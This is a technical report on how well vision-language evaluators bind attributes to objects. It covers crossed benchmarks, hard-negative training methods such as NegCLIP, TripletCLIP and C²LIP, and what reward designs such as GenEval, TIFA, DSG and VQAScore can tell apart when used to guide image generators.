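The invented item from earlier passes GroupMatch because the correct pairing totals 0.56 and the swapped pairing totals 0.48. The preferences a and b cancel in this comparison, so an item passes whenever g is greater than zero. Random scores pass half the time because the two possible pairings are equally likely to win. For k images and k captions, random scores pass with probability 1/k! under GroupMatch and (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)! under the group score. With three of each, these probabilities are 1 in 6 and 1 in 60.

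They applied both measures to Winoground and to ColorSwap, a crossed test in which the captions exchange colour words.

| Model | Winoground, group | Winoground, match | ColorSwap, group | ColorSwap, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 17% | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| CLIP (B/16) | 7% | 60% | 12% | 78% |
| SigLIP (B/16) | 10% | 67% | 30% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 91% | 91% | 97% |

CLIP's 78% on ColorSwap is well above chance, so its scores contain some information about which colour goes with which object, which its group score of 12% does not show. But part of every increase over the group score comes from the higher chance level, and CLIP's 60% on Winoground is only 10 points above chance.

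Zhu and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1's 91% on Winoground as the first result above the human level of 85.5%. The comparison is unfair to the crowdworkers because their figure is a group score. Any item that passes the group score also passes GroupMatch, so the crowdworkers' matching score must be at least 85.5%.

A developer can turn a model's GroupMatch result into a higher group score by fine-tuning the model on the pairings it has chosen until its scores agree with them. Test-time matching repeats this without using the correct answers. In each round, the model trains only on the items where its preferred pairing wins by a clear margin. These are typically 15% to 30% of the items at first, and the required margin then shrinks until the training covers nearly all of them. Test-time matching raised SigLIP from 67% to 72.5% on Winoground and from 88% to 94% on ColorSwap.

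The method also helped on SugarCrepe, where each item has one image and the two measures are identical. Its gains therefore don't come only from the change of measure.

The matching score is too lenient, however, for an evaluator used as a reward. GroupMatch works only when each of two captions is known to match one of two images. When a generator is given a prompt, there is only one caption, all the images may be wrong, and the evaluator scores each image separately. It has to compare the images correctly without that information, so g must exceed the preference for one image over another. When SigLIP had to match all of Winoground's images and captions at once, without being told which belonged to the same item, its accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

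The image score is the closest match to best-of-N sampling and to reinforcement learning that compares images for one prompt. The group score fits these uses less well because it also penalizes a preference for one caption, which makes no difference when every image has the same prompt. But filtering training data with a fixed cutoff compares different images with different captions, so the group score is the minimum test for that use.

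A developer can sometimes use the information that GroupMatch reveals. Subtracting an image's score for the swapped prompt from its score for the real prompt cancels the preference b. In the invented item, with "a blue cube and a red sphere" as the prompt, the correct image gets 0.24 − 0.22 = 0.02 and the swapped image gets 0.26 − 0.32 = −0.06, so the correct image now ranks higher, although its ordinary score is lower. But the subtraction only guards against swaps that the developer has written out, and an image with none of the requested objects might get a difference near zero. The difference could therefore supplement the ordinary score but not replace it.

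### A minimum test before using an evaluator as a reward

ARO, CREPE, SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++ keep the image fixed and change the caption, whereas a reward is used to compare images for a fixed prompt. Good results on these benchmarks are encouraging but do not establish that an evaluator is safe to optimize against. ColorSwap, Winoground and Cola include comparisons between images for a fixed caption. Hsieh and colleagues describe Cola as 210 captions, each with a correct image and one that combines the same objects and attributes wrongly.

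A minimum test would use crossed pairs of images that differ in which object has which attribute, and score them with the exact question and settings planned for training. The main result should be the image score on attribute swaps, with ties counted as failures. A few more comparisons would help explain the failures.

| Comparison for the same prompt | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Correct image against one with a colour nobody asked for | The evaluator doesn't recognize the attribute |
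| Correct image against the swapped image | It doesn't register the pairing strongly enough |
| The same two images, with the prompt reworded | Its judgement depends on the wording |
| A plain correct image against a more attractive swapped image | Its preference for attractive images outweighs the pairing |

An evaluator that passes the first comparison and fails the second behaves like a bag-of-features score. The last comparison matters because generated images also differ in quality, and those differences may outweigh a small advantage for the correct pairing.

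The test should include scenes with more than two objects, objects that share colours or shapes, and objects in unusual colours, since each of these caused errors in earlier experiments. It should also give separate results for colour, size, material and texture. Using more items puts a tighter limit on the evaluator's likely failure rate. If an evaluator makes no mistakes on 300 independent items, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of similar items. With 30 items, that limit is about 10%.

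Accuracy on attribute swaps should be reported separately because an overall average can hide failures on them. Attribute swaps make up 9% of SugarCrepe, so an evaluator that guessed on all of them and got everything else right would still score about 96%.

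## What training on hard negatives teaches

CLIP's training batches rarely include a swapped caption, so one possible fix is to write such captions and add them to every batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this to train NegCLIP, and most later methods build on it. Koishigarina and colleagues also used swapped captions in training the linear map they added to CLIP's frozen encoders, but NegCLIP changes the encoders themselves.

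### How NegCLIP uses altered captions

NegCLIP starts from an ordinary CLIP model and continues training on captioned COCO photographs. The procedure has four steps.

1. A program writes an altered version of each caption by exchanging two nouns, noun phrases, adjectives, adverbs or verb phrases. If a horse is eating grass and a zebra is drinking water, for example, it might exchange the horse and the zebra.
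2. For each image in a batch, the program picks one of the three images that CLIP rates as most similar. It adds that image to the batch, along with its caption and altered caption.
3. The model computes the similarity of each of the N images in the batch with all 2N captions.
4. The loss falls when the model picks the right caption for each image out of the 2N, and the right image for each original caption out of the N. Altered captions have no matching image, so they take no part in the second task.

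If s_ij is the similarity of image i with caption j, and s′_ij is its similarity with the altered version of caption j, the first task gives image i the loss

L_i = −ln [ exp(k·s_ii) / (Σ_j exp(k·s_ij) + Σ_j exp(k·s′_ij)) ]

On the ARO benchmark, training on hard negatives raised CLIP's accuracy from 62% to 71% on attribute swaps and from 63% to 81% on relation swaps. On the two tests with shuffled captions, accuracy rose from 46% to 86% and from 59% to 91%.

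### What a swapped caption adds to the gradient

The gradient of this loss with respect to a wrong caption's similarity is k times the probability that the model gives that caption. In the earlier example, the right caption had a similarity of 0.30 and each of 32,767 unrelated captions had 0.10. If a swapped caption ties with the right one at 0.30, the model gives it a probability of about one half. Its gradient is about 15,000 times the combined gradient of the unrelated captions.

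The direction of the gradient also differs. When two captions tie, training moves the image's vector along the difference between their vectors, and whatever the captions share cancels out. Suppose both captions have the pair entries from the worked example (red cube, red sphere, blue cube, blue sphere), while the image vector so far has only features. The difference between the correct caption and the swapped one is then proportional to

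(0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, −1, 1)

The four feature entries are zero, so the training update affects only the pairing. An unrelated caption about a dog in a kitchen differs from the correct caption mostly in its features, so training on it teaches the model almost nothing about pairing.

However, the model can also lower this loss without learning to bind. Suppose it learns to recognize captions that a program has altered, perhaps because they sound odd, and subtracts 0.05 from their similarity with every image. With k = 100, the loss in the example falls from 0.69 to about 0.007. Training doesn't discourage this, because an altered caption is never the right answer.

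For the original image, the right caption scores 2(a + g) higher than the altered one, where a and g are the caption preference and pairing effect from the previous section. Raising either a or g increases this gap, but only g measures binding.

### Comparing captions with each other

In *Contrasting intra-modal and ranking cross-modal hard negatives to enhance visio-linguistic compositional understanding*, Zhang, Awal and Agrawal (2023) argued that NegCLIP's loss doesn't make full use of the altered captions. To train their model, CE-CLIP, they made four altered versions of each caption. One swaps two nouns. For the other three, they removed an adjective, a verb or a noun and had a language model fill the gap. The replacement adjective is therefore usually a new attribute, such as "plastic" for "wooden", rather than one that belongs to another object in the scene.

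They kept NegCLIP's loss and added two more. If S is the cosine similarity times k, I is the image, T is its caption and T₁ to T₄ are the altered versions, the new losses are

L_text = ln Σ_m exp(S(T, T_m))

L_rank = Σ_m max(0, S(I, T_m) − S(I, T) + h_m)

The first loss pushes the caption's vector away from those of its altered versions and doesn't involve the image. The second loss requires the image to match its own caption better than each altered one by a margin h_m, and has no effect once that margin is met. The margin is the true caption's average lead over the altered ones at the previous training step, capped at 10, so the task gets harder as the model improves. At k = 100, the cap corresponds to a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity.

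Zhang and colleagues trained versions with different losses on a larger dataset to see what each loss contributed. On ARO's attribute swaps, CLIP scored 63% and a version with altered captions in the ordinary contrastive loss scored 72%. Adding the text loss raised the score to 76%, adding the ranking loss instead raised it to 73%, and adding both raised it to 77%. Most of the improvement came from the altered captions, and most of the rest came from the text loss, which doesn't use images.

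### Adding images for the altered captions

A more direct way to prevent a blanket penalty on altered captions is to give each one an image that it describes correctly. *TripletCLIP* (Patel, Kusumba and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite millions of captions and an image generator, SDXL-Turbo, to illustrate the rewritten captions. It applies NegCLIP's loss twice, once to the original image, for which the altered caption is wrong, and once to the synthetic image, for which the original caption is wrong.

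For the synthetic image, the altered caption's lead is 2(g − a). The model picks the right caption for both images only if g > |a|, so it can no longer succeed just by giving altered captions lower scores. Winoground's text score requires the same condition.

Patel and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on 2.6 million and 8.6 million image-text pairs. The table shows the models' accuracy on SugarCrepe, whose captions Hsieh and colleagues balanced so that plausibility and grammar don't reveal the answer.

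| Altered material in training | All items, 2.6M pairs | Attribute swaps, 2.6M | All items, 8.6M pairs | Attribute swaps, 8.6M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 49% | 64% | 58% |
| Captions written by rules (NegCLIP) | 57% | 51% | 68% | 62% |
| Captions written by a language model | 62% | 55% | 73% | 65% |
| The same captions, with images (TripletCLIP) | 63% | 58% | 74% | 64% |

Better captions account for more of the overall gain than the images do. On attribute swaps, the images helped in the smaller training run but not in the larger one. One reason may be that few of the altered captions exchange attributes. Neither example in the language model's instructions does so. One moves a dog from the left of a cat to the right, and the other changes a red helmet to blue and a dirt road to gravel.

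Patel and colleagues also scored the models on 50,000 crossed items of the same kind as their training data, using Winoground's three measures.

| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53% | 30% | 25% |
| NegCLIP | 55% | 30% | 26% |
| Trained on the language model's captions, without images | 37% | 31% | 20% |
| TripletCLIP | 92% | 67% | 64% |

The model in the third row behaves as we would expect of one that penalizes altered captions. It did much better than NegCLIP on SugarCrepe, where the altered caption is always wrong, but worse than plain CLIP here, where the altered caption is right for one of the two images. Adding the synthetic images removed this problem. Patel and colleagues attribute part of TripletCLIP's improvement to spurious correlations in the data. One of these may be a recognizable style in the synthetic images.

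The synthetic images can also be wrong, because an image generator that mixes up attributes will sometimes draw the wrong pairing, and training will then treat that image as correct. Patel and colleagues used a CLIP model to filter out poor matches, which improved the average SugarCrepe score, but this filter is unlikely to remove an image whose only fault is swapped attributes.

### Gains that shrink on a fairer test

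If NegCLIP partly learns to recognize altered captions, its advantage should be largest on captions altered the same way as those in its training data. Hsieh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO with one type of alteration at a time, then comparing accuracy on captions altered by rules with accuracy on SugarCrepe. Both tests used COCO captions and offered two choices.

| Alteration in training | Rule-made replacements | Rule-made swaps | Rule-made negations | SugarCrepe replacements | SugarCrepe swaps |
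|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76% | 72% | 77% | 81% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning without altered captions | 77% | 69% | 61% | 85% | 71% |
| Replacements | 95% | 90% | 85% | 88% | 75% |
| Swaps | 83% | 94% | 78% | 86% | 76% |
| Negations | 77% | 69% | 99.5% | 85% | 70% |

The second row, ordinary fine-tuning, is the proper baseline because training on COCO captions improves accuracy on SugarCrepe even without altered captions. It raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps by nearly 8 percentage points. Training on swaps added only 5 more, compared with a gain of 26 on rule-made swaps. People scored 99.5% on SugarCrepe's swaps, 23 points above the best fine-tuned model.

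Each type of training also did best on its own type of rule-made test. Training on negation was the extreme case, with near-perfect accuracy on negated captions and almost no change on the other tests. A model can get this result just by penalizing the word "not". Training on replacements also improved accuracy on rule-made swaps. The model may have learned real binding, or it may have learned to notice odd captions in general. The gain on SugarCrepe's swaps was much smaller, from 71% to 75%, which mostly supports the second explanation.

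Hsieh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a different CLIP model from scratch. Training on swaps raised accuracy from 60% to 92% on rule-made swaps and from 60% to 68% on the swaps in SugarCrepe.

### Harmless rewordings

A model that has learned to penalize altered captions will probably also penalize those whose wording has changed but whose meaning has not. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) call such captions hard positives in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. They made 28,748 by changing the order of phrases, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" to "the open door and the crouched cat", and 27,443 by substituting a synonym, such as "near" for "next to".

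In the table, the first column for each type of alteration shows how often the wrong caption scored below the original. The second shows how often it scored below both correct captions.

| Model | Swaps, original only | Swaps, both correct captions | Replacements, original only | Replacements, both correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| CLIP | 60.5% | 49.6% | 61.6% | 46.8% |
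| NegCLIP | 70.9% | 56.7% | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| DAC-LLM | 72.0% | 61.1% | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |

DAC-LLM is a CLIP model fine-tuned on extra correct captions and on captions made wrong by rule-based or machine-written replacements. It beats CLIP by 26 points on replacements, but by only 2 when a harmless rewording must also score higher than the wrong caption. On average, it gave original captions a similarity of 0.160, wrong ones 0.134, and harmless rewordings 0.131, slightly below the wrong ones.

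The results for swaps are less damaging, since NegCLIP keeps about two-thirds of its 10-point lead over CLIP. Some of what it learned therefore seems to concern which attribute belongs to which object. But it also became more erratic, with the wrong caption scoring between the two correct ones on 26% of items, up from 22%.

Kamath and colleagues argue that detecting alterations is enough because every alteration the model sees in training makes the caption wrong, as the loss analysis above would suggest. They also argue that this oversensitivity carries over from one type of alteration to another, but the evidence for that is weaker, since models trained on swaps were somewhat less erratic than plain CLIP on replacements.

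Their remedy is to train on hard positives as well as hard negatives, and they generated one of each for 591,753 COCO captions. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised accuracy with both correct captions from 55.7% to 58.0% on replacements, but only from 60.5% to 61.1% on swaps. The hard positives have to match the type of alteration, because a model trained only on reordered captions stayed weak on synonyms and vice versa. Ordinary paraphrases, which change much more of the sentence, didn't help. In two models that differed only in this respect, adding paraphrases lowered accuracy on swaps from 62% to 45%.

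When a reward ranks several images for the same prompt, a fixed penalty for the prompt's wording lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The penalty does no harm here, but it does not help either, even if it raised the benchmark score. A model can therefore improve a great deal on caption tests and be no better at choosing images.

The penalty does matter when a developer compares scores for different captions. On average, DAC-LLM scores correct captions about 0.07 lower than CLIP does, so a data filter with a cutoff of 0.2 that suited CLIP would reject the typical correct pair. The problem is worse if the policy writes text, as an image captioner does, because training could raise the reward by making captions sound like the unaltered ones in the evaluator's training data, whether or not they describe the image better.

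### Training on noun phrases instead

*No Hard Negatives Required* avoids altered captions. Its method, C²LIP, is based on the observation that a long caption is easy to match to its image without binding attributes to objects, because few other images contain all the same things. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match this way, since another image in the batch may well contain a couch and something else that is red.

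C²LIP starts from SigLIP, a contrastive model that judges each image-text pair separately instead of picking one caption out of the batch. If v_i is the vector for image i and t_j is the vector for caption j, SigLIP's loss for a batch of N images is

L_caption = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j ln σ(z_ij·(k·v_i·t_j + u))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), z_ij is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, and k and u are learned numbers. A standard language tool finds the noun phrases in each caption. The method then averages the text encoder's word vectors within each phrase to get a phrase vector c_j. With K phrases in the batch, the new phrase loss is

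L_phrase = −(1/K) Σ_i Σ_j ln σ(z_ij·(k·v_i·c_j + u))

where z_ij is now 1 if phrase j comes from the caption of image i.

A third loss addresses the step in which SigLIP compresses all the patches of an image into one vector. It replaces v_i with a vector pooled specially for each phrase:

v̂_i(c) = Σ_p w_p(c)·x_p

L_patch = −(1/K) Σ_i Σ_j ln σ(z_ij·(k·v̂_i(c_j)·c_j + u))

Here x_p is the vector for patch p, and the weight w_p(c) is larger for patches that resemble the phrase. The total loss is L_caption + L_phrase + 0.01·L_patch.

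The earlier image, with a red cube in one patch and a blue sphere in the other, shows why this can help. Let each patch and each phrase be the sum of its feature vectors, and let each patch's weight be proportional to the exponential of its dot product with the phrase. For "red cube", the red cube's patch gets a weight of 0.88, and the pooled vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the phrase. For "blue cube", each patch matches one word, so both get a weight of 0.5 and the similarity is 0.71. If we add up the patches without weights, as a bag-of-features score does, both phrases score 0.71.

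C²LIP uses this pooling only in training. At inference it still compares one image vector with one text vector, so it takes no more compute to run, but those two vectors have to preserve the pairing. The paper acknowledges that this final step is still not ideal.

On SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, SigLIP scored 71.5%. Fine-tuning it on the same data with its usual loss raised the score to 74.2%, adding the phrase loss raised it to 78.5%, and then adding the patch loss raised it to 78.8%. Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from the short phrases. The paper also tested earlier models. In the table, CLIP's result on SugarCrepe++, which requires two correct captions to beat the wrong one, comes from the benchmark's own tests.

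| Model | SugarCrepe, attribute swaps | SugarCrepe++, attribute swaps | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| CLIP (B/32) | 64% | 45% | 63% |
| NegCLIP | 75% | 55% | 56% |
| CE-CLIP | 77% | 32% | 40% |
| TripletCLIP | 70% | 44% | 46% |
| SigLIP | 71.5% | 56% | 76% |
| C²LIP | 79% | 66% | 73.5% |

CE-CLIP ranks second on SugarCrepe but falls to chance when a reworded version of the correct caption must also score higher than the incorrect one. NegCLIP keeps its lead over CLIP on both tests, in line with what Kamath and colleagues found for swaps. C²LIP scores highest on both, though part of its advantage over the CLIP-based models comes from starting with SigLIP.

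The last column shows accuracy at naming the main object in a photograph by comparing the photograph with the names of 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues had reported almost no loss on ImageNet for CE-CLIP, but they trained a new classifier on its image vectors. A reward compares the image directly with text, without such a classifier, and CE-CLIP lost 23 points on that comparison. C²LIP lost fewer than 3 points, and it improved at finding the right caption or image in two standard collections.

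C²LIP's gains are less impressive elsewhere. It scored 67% on swapped objects, against 75% for NegCLIP. Replacing SigLIP's image encoder with C²LIP's in a multimodal language model raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points on SugarCrepe and 1.6 on SugarCrepe++.

### Hard negatives for multimodal language models

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) applied the idea to models that answer questions. Its benchmark, CompHall, has 2,860 questions about spatial relations, attributes, counts and part-whole relations. Each has one right answer and two wrong ones, so random guessing would score about 33%. For "What color is the handle in the image?", one wrong answer is normally the colour of another object in the image and the other is an unrelated colour. A program generated the questions from existing image annotations, and nobody checked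 them by hand.

Chodavarapu got a blind baseline by replacing each image with a plain gray one. Each cell shows accuracy with the real image first, then with the gray one.

| Questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 28% / 32% | 43% / 34% | 42% / 40% |
| Attribute | 56% / 34% | 79% / 40% | 77% / 54% |
| Counting | 31% / 29% | 38% / 25% | 37% / 26% |
| Part-whole | 67% / 66% | 80% / 78% | 88% / 90% |

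The part-whole questions, which ask for example whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man, hardly test vision. The attribute questions do depend on the image and are the closest to attribute binding. When LLaVA-NeXT got one wrong, it chose the colour of another object in 17 of 22 cases, compared with 29 of 63 when it was given a gray image. This resembles how people make more conjunction errors than feature errors. The other two models showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance.

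The training method gives each answer a score s, the average log-probability of its tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes). With s⁺ for the right answer and s₁ and s₂ for the wrong ones, the loss is

L = −s⁺ + 0.5·L_contrast + 0.3·L_choice

L_contrast = ½ [max(0, 0.5 − s⁺ + s₁) + max(0, 0.5 − s⁺ + s₂)]

L_choice = −ln [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) ]

The first term trains the model to produce the right answer, the second trains it to favor that answer over each wrong one by a margin of 0.5, and the third treats the three answers as a multiple-choice question.

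The first version of the code averaged scores over the whole input, and about 97% of the scored positions were placeholders that mark where the image goes. These are identical for right and wrong answers, so including them shrank the average gap between the two to 0.004, far below the margin of 0.5. In the corrected version, which scores only the answer, the average gap was 0.83. Averaging a three-token answer over a 600-token input would shrink the gap by about this much.

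The mistake barely showed in overall accuracy on CompHall, which went from 48.5% to 49.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 53.0% to 52.5% for LLaVA-NeXT. But on counting questions from CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 63% to 13%. Anyone who trains an evaluator this way should check which tokens count toward the loss and test the evaluator on questions from another source.

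With the corrected loss, only one of the three models clearly improved on CompHall.

| Model | Real image, before and after | Gray image, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.5% → 51.1% | 39.2% → 44.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 53.0% → 59.8% | 39.0% → 42.6% |
| Idefics2 | 52.2% → 52.6% | 45.9% → 48.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 improved more without the image than with it, so it mostly learned which answers are likely. On the attribute questions, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 73% to 72% with the image and LLaVA-NeXT stayed at 79%. Both improved by 4 to 5 points with a gray image. There is no sign that the training improved colour binding, though the test has only about 100 attribute questions, too few to detect a small gain.

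The wrong answers may not have contributed anything. When Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-1.5 on right answers alone, the model scored 51.3%, compared with 51.5% for the full loss in the same comparison.

### Transfer to spatial questions

The results on CV-Bench's spatial questions are more encouraging. Each question has two options, and Chodavarapu asked it with the options in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second.

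| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| All four types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Spatial only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| All except spatial | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

All three models improved, and most of the gain required spatial training questions. The models stayed near chance with a gray image, so the improvement depends on vision. Without the control for order, in the benchmark's own order, LLaVA-1.5's gain from all four types looked twice as large and Idefics2's almost disappeared.

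Some of the gain extends to new words. Training LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right" raised its accuracy on "above" and "below" from 65% to 79%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all spatial questions. LLaVA-1.5 gained only about 3 points in the same test.

But these questions are about where objects are, not which object has which colour, so a model could become much better at telling left from right and still give full marks to an image with the colours swapped. The improvement also didn't extend far to other formats or skills. On true-or-false statements about spatial relations, the largest gain was 3 points. Training on all four types of question did not improve counting in any of the models, though training on spatial questions alone raised counting scores by about 4 points in two of them.

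Fine-tuning also biased LLaVA-1.5 toward answering "yes". Chodavarapu asked the model whether various objects were present in an image, with absent objects chosen because they were likely to draw a false "yes". The right answer was "yes" half the time. The original model answered "yes" 43% of the time and the fine-tuned one 62%, which lowered accuracy from 82% to 77%. Training on right answers alone caused most of the same shift. VQAScore and similar rewards use the probability of "yes" as the score, so a model with this bias would give higher scores to images that lack the requested objects.

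All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best current models, which may start with better binding and respond differently to training on hard negatives.

### Using such a model as a reward

A reward's pairing effect g must exceed its preference b for one image over another, and training on altered captions doesn't directly reduce b. Even TripletCLIP's loss never contrasts the original image with the synthetic one for the same caption, which may be why its image score (67%) is so far below its text score (92%).

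A loss designed for a reward would include that competition. Patel and colleagues tried a version in which each caption had to match its own image better than the synthetic one. It raised average SugarCrepe accuracy only from 54% to 56%, and they concluded that negative images alone do little to improve composition. But SugarCrepe tests models on choosing captions, so it doesn't measure whether the model became better at choosing images. The idea is worth testing with crossed images, ideally ones whose pairing people have checked.

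Narrow training is also riskier when an optimizer is involved, because the optimizer produces images that the evaluator has never seen and favours those that score highest. A model that has learned to penalize a few kinds of altered caption has no particular protection against a new kind of wrong image. All the experiments here used fixed sets of images, so their accuracy figures are better read as an upper limit on how reliable such a model would be under optimization.

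Among the contrastive models compared here, C²LIP is the best starting point because its gains hold when captions are reworded and come with little loss on other tasks. It still fails about a third of SugarCrepe++'s attribute swaps. With little compute, it could filter out images that lack the requested objects or colours, but checking which object has which attribute would require a second evaluator.

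## What each kind of image reward checks

Suppose a generator produces three images for the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere". The first is correct, the second has the colours swapped, and the third shows a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. The third image contains everything the prompt mentions, but most people would probably count it as wrong because of the two extra objects.

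Six reward designs are common. CLIPScore compares one vector for the image with one for the prompt. Preference models such as PickScore, HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward predict which image people would choose. GenEval finds each object with a detector and then classifies its colour. TIFA breaks the prompt into questions for a multimodal model to answer, and Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) adds dependencies between the questions. VQAScore is based on one yes-or-no question about the whole prompt.

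The table assumes that CLIPScore is an exact bag-of-features score and that every detector and question-answering model works perfectly, so it shows only what each design can distinguish.

| Reward | Correct image | Swapped image | Four-object image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | High | Equally high | Equally high |
| PickScore, HPS, ImageReward | Depends partly on looks | Depends partly on looks | Depends partly on looks |
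| GenEval | Pass | Fail | Depends on which cube and sphere it checks |
| TIFA, presence questions only | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| TIFA or DSG, with a colour question for each object | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 to 4 of 4 |
| VQAScore | Yes | No | Yes, if extra objects are allowed |

### Similarity scores and preference models

CLIPScore is based on the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's. In the earlier additive example, the four-object image contains each colour and each shape twice, so its vector is exactly twice the correct image's. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the correct, swapped and four-object images all score 1. If the vectors also have an entry for each pair of colour and shape, the swapped image scores 0.67, as before, but the four-object image scores 0.91. A contrastive model that binds attributes correctly may therefore still give a high score to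 an image with extra objects.

To train a preference model, developers have people rank images generated from the same prompt, and the model learns to predict the rankings with a single number r. A standard formula for two images is

P(people prefer image 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

When people chose image 1, training raises the predicted probability that image 1 is preferred. PickScore and HPS are fine-tuned CLIP models, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, which processes image and text together.

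A preference model learns about binding only to the extent that binding affected people's choices. It is supposed to prefer some images over others (b in the notation of the crossed tests), though such a preference would be a flaw in a measure of alignment. An image with swapped attributes therefore wins if its better appearance outweighs the penalty for the wrong pairing. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) points out that these models combine aesthetics, realism and alignment in one number, so you can't tell from the score alone which of them decided the ranking.

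### Finding the objects before checking their colours

GenEval, which Ghosh and colleagues proposed as an alternative, checks a prompt with two coloured objects in five steps.

1. A detector trained on COCO photographs marks every object it finds with a confidence above 0.3.
2. If either requested object is missing, the image fails.
3. For each requested object, the program crops the image to that object and paints the background gray.
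4. CLIP compares the crop with captions of the form "a photo of a [colour] [object]" and picks the best match among the candidate colours.
5. The image passes if both colours are right.

As a formula, with each bracket equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise:

GenEval(image) = [cube found] · [sphere found] · [cube's crop is red] · [sphere's crop is blue]

The detector recognizes only COCO's 80 object types, which don't include cubes and spheres, but the method would work the same way with a detector that recognized them. The swapped image fails because the cube's crop is blue.

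CLIP is poor at binding, but it can do the colour check here because each crop contains one object on a gray background, so there is no other colour to confuse with the object's. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much each step matters by comparing the results with human judgments on the attribute-binding prompts, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

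| Method | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Colour check on the whole image | 0.01 |
| Crop only | 0.33 |
| Gray background only | 0.47 |
| Crop and gray background | 0.49 |
| CLIPScore with a tuned cutoff | 0.47 |
| Two people | 0.65 |

CLIPScore's 0.47 looks surprisingly high for a score that is barely sensitive to pairing. One likely reason is that a third of the images in the study were web photographs that CLIP had retrieved for the prompt. GenEval passed none of these photographs on attribute binding. The web has few photographs of, say, a blue cow, so most of the retrieved ones presumably lacked a requested object or colour, which a presence check can detect. A score can therefore agree with people on "attribute binding" prompts without being able to reject swapped images.

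GenEval checks the number of objects against the prompt only in its counting task. On a colour prompt, an extra cube doesn't by itself make an image fail. The result for the four-object image depends on which cube and which sphere the program sends to CLIP.

### Questions about parts of the prompt

A detector limits the prompts that a reward can handle. To cover any prompt, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had the language model GPT-3 list the elements of the prompt and write two questions about each one. One should get the answer "yes", and the other has the element itself as its answer. If a_i is the expected answer to question i and â_i is the multimodal model's answer, the score for N questions is

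TIFA(image) = (1/N) Σ_i [â_i = a_i]

For "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the questions include "Is there an ocean?", which checks presence, and "Is the dog wet?", which checks binding.

Splitting a prompt into questions can keep or lose the pairing between attributes and objects, depending on how the language model words the questions. Here are two ways to split the running prompt.

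| Questions | Correct | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cube? Is there a sphere? Is anything red? Is anything blue? | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Is there a cube? Is there a sphere? Is the cube red? Is the sphere blue? | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The first list has already lost the pairing before the multimodal model sees the image.

TIFA filters its questions, but the filter wouldn't remove those that check only for presence. A second language model answers each question from the prompt alone, and TIFA keeps the question if that answer matches the expected one. "Is anything red?" would pass because the prompt implies that something is. Hu and colleagues found only 7 unreasonable questions among 1,000 that had passed the filter, but a presence check is a reasonable question. To find out whether the questions test binding, a developer has to check whether the prompt with its attributes swapped would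 give the same answers to all of them.

Neither list rules out extra objects, so the four-object image gets full marks on the first. On the second, "Is the cube red?" has no clear answer when there are two cubes, and a model might say "yes" because one of them is red. Adding the question "How many cubes are there?" would expose the extra cube.

DSG addresses a different problem. If an image has a red sphere and no cube, a model may correctly say that there is no cube but still answer "yes" to "Is the cube red?". DSG arranges the questions in a graph and gives credit for an answer only if the questions it depends on also got a "yes":

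DSG(image) = (1/N) Σ_i [answer i is yes] · Π_p [answer p is yes]

where p runs over the parents of question i. "Is there a cube?" is the parent of "Is the cube red?", so the second answer no longer earns credit when the cube is missing. In the swapped image both parents get a "yes", and the score is 2 of 4, as before. Dependencies make the score more consistent, but the binding still comes from the wording of the colour questions.

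### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore is the probability that a multimodal model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. It doesn't split the prompt into separate questions, so it can't lose the pairing that way. Whether it rejects the swapped image depends on the model. AIhub's *VQAScore* (2024), an article by the method's developers, argues that decomposing prompts is error-prone. Its example is a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily. DSG generates the question "Is there another person?", which the article calls irrelevant. In this report's terms, that question is a presence check, and any image of two people would pass it, whichever of them is angry.

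The disadvantage is that a single number doesn't show which part of the prompt failed. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) also notes that VQAScore can miss small distortions and errors confined to one part of the image. And the question doesn't cover extra objects, so "yes" is a defensible answer for the four-object image, which does show a red cube and a blue sphere.

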